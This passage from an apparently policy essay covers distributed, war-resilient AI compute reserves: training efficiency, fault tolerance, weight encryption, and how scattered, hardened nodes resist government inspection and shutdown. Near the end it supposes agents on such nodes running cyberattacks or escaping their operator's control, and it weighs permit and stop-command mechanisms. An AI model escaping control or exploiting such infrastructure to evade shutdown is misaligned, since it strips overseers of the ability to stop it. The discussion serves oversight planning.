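A reserve with faster links still has the same number of chips, and splitting them into many groups makes them less effective. Epoch AI reports that training with DiLoCo on eight nodes takes 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training to reach the same result. Extending the trend, it estimates that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as a single site. On the same trend, 100 nodes would need about 2.5 times as much. A hundred one-megawatt containers would then take three months to repeat Grok 4's training instead of five weeks, and a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations would take about a year and a half.

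That may be too pessimistic. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found no clear loss of quality with eight groups of chips and only a slight one with 16. They expect the method to do better as models grow, but the largest model in their paper had nine billion weights.

Memory limits what each node can do. Training requires about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips must store corrections to each weight and running averages as well as the weight itself. Training a trillion-weight model thus takes about 16 terabytes. A 72-chip rack has almost 21 terabytes, so one container or AI1 satellite could hold a full training copy. An eight-chip server could run the model but not train it.

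One newer method lets smaller nodes take part by having each train only some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used it to train a two-billion-weight model over the internet on 16 separate graphics chips, each with 48 gigabytes of memory.

Pluralis instead divided its Pluralis-8B model into seven stages and gave each node only one (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). No node holds the whole model, so a captured node would also be less valuable to an enemy. But if an attack destroyed every copy of one stage, the rest of the model would be useless until the operator restored that stage from a backup.

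Scattered nodes will sometimes fail or lose contact. In Google's newer method, each group of chips trains at its own pace and sends pieces of its model to a central program. The program combines whatever has arrived without waiting for missing groups, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. When a group returns, it copies the latest model weights and resumes training.

Google's researchers tested the method by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight groups, the system used 88 percent of its capacity for useful training, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that can shrink and regrow around failures. The 40-day Pluralis-8B run continued through 607 real node departures. In smaller experiments, its developers found that training suffered when fewer than about 85 percent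 of nodes took part in the averaging, but recovered after the system removed the failed nodes.

Random failures are easier to handle than an attack, which could remove half the nodes at once or hit the computers that run the central program. An operator could keep a standby copy of that program elsewhere. Any surviving node with a full copy of the weights could also restart the run, though with much less computing power.

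### Getting a reserve ready

The reserve should store trained weights before anyone needs them. At 100 megabits a second, 500 gigabytes take 11 hours to download, and an attack may leave links slower or overloaded. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). If the operator installed the best open model every six months, the reserve's model would be at most about ten months behind the best closed ones. Agents also need local copies of the maps, manuals and software they use, because the websites they normally visit may be down.

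A reserve that runs a closed model needs to encrypt the weights to protect them from theft. If the only system that releases the decryption key is in a main data center, destroying that data center would also leave the reserve unable to unlock the model. The owner could split the key among five people in different cities, so that any three could unlock the model and no single person could steal it.

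The staff need to know how to start the generators, replace a failed pump and restart the model without the manufacturer's help. They also need legal permission to move data and computing work into the reserve. Ukraine changed its data storage law only about a week before the invasion.

Rehearsals would show what the owner has overlooked. Software engineers practice chaos engineering, causing failures on purpose to see whether a system recovers. Google's researchers did this in simulation. The owner could go further and disconnect the reserve from the grid and the internet for a week, long enough to use up a typical supply of diesel and expose any program that still depends on a distant server.

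### When hidden computers are hard to inspect or stop

A government may also want to inspect or stop computing, for example when a company is illegally training a dangerous model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes large data centers as an attractive means of governing AI because they are easy to detect and few organizations own them. Training across scattered computers would make this oversight harder. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports a similar worry that governments could lose track of who has enough computing power to train frontier models.

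Epoch AI thinks projects that train models over the internet are unlikely to gather enough chips for frontier training this decade. It still expects them to limit what regulation can achieve, because rules enforced at large data centers wouldn't cover the models these projects train.

These sources discuss chips spread over many sites, not computers designed to survive a war. Such computers would make the problem worse because they would be harder to inspect and shut down. Inspectors can walk into a building in Memphis, but they would have to raise a sealed vessel from the seabed, and they couldn't open a satellite at all. Cutting the grid connection stops most data centers, but it wouldn't stop a node powered by waves, sunlight or a reactor.

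Hidden training sites could also upset the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described, in which states hold back because rivals could sabotage their AI projects. A one-megawatt reserve would not threaten that standoff, because it would need a decade to repeat Grok 4's training. A hundred such units linked by good fiber might do it in a few months, and a rival that suspected they existed might attack earlier or more widely.

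The risk from inference is more immediate. One megawatt can run about 2,000 agents. If those agents were carrying out cyberattacks or had escaped their operator's control, the features that protect the reserve from an enemy would also make it harder for the authorities to shut it down.

An operator could program each node to stop unless it regularly receives a signed permit. That would let a regulator shut down a node it could not reach, but an enemy could do the same by jamming the signal. A 90-day permit would keep the reserve running through a long disruption, but the regulator might have to wait three months for a dangerous system to stop. Also sending a stop command would be faster, provided the node had a working link and nobody had tampered with its software. The owner could also let inspectors check the hardware and software before deployment and tell a few of them where each node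 is, though each person told increases the risk that an enemy learns the locations.
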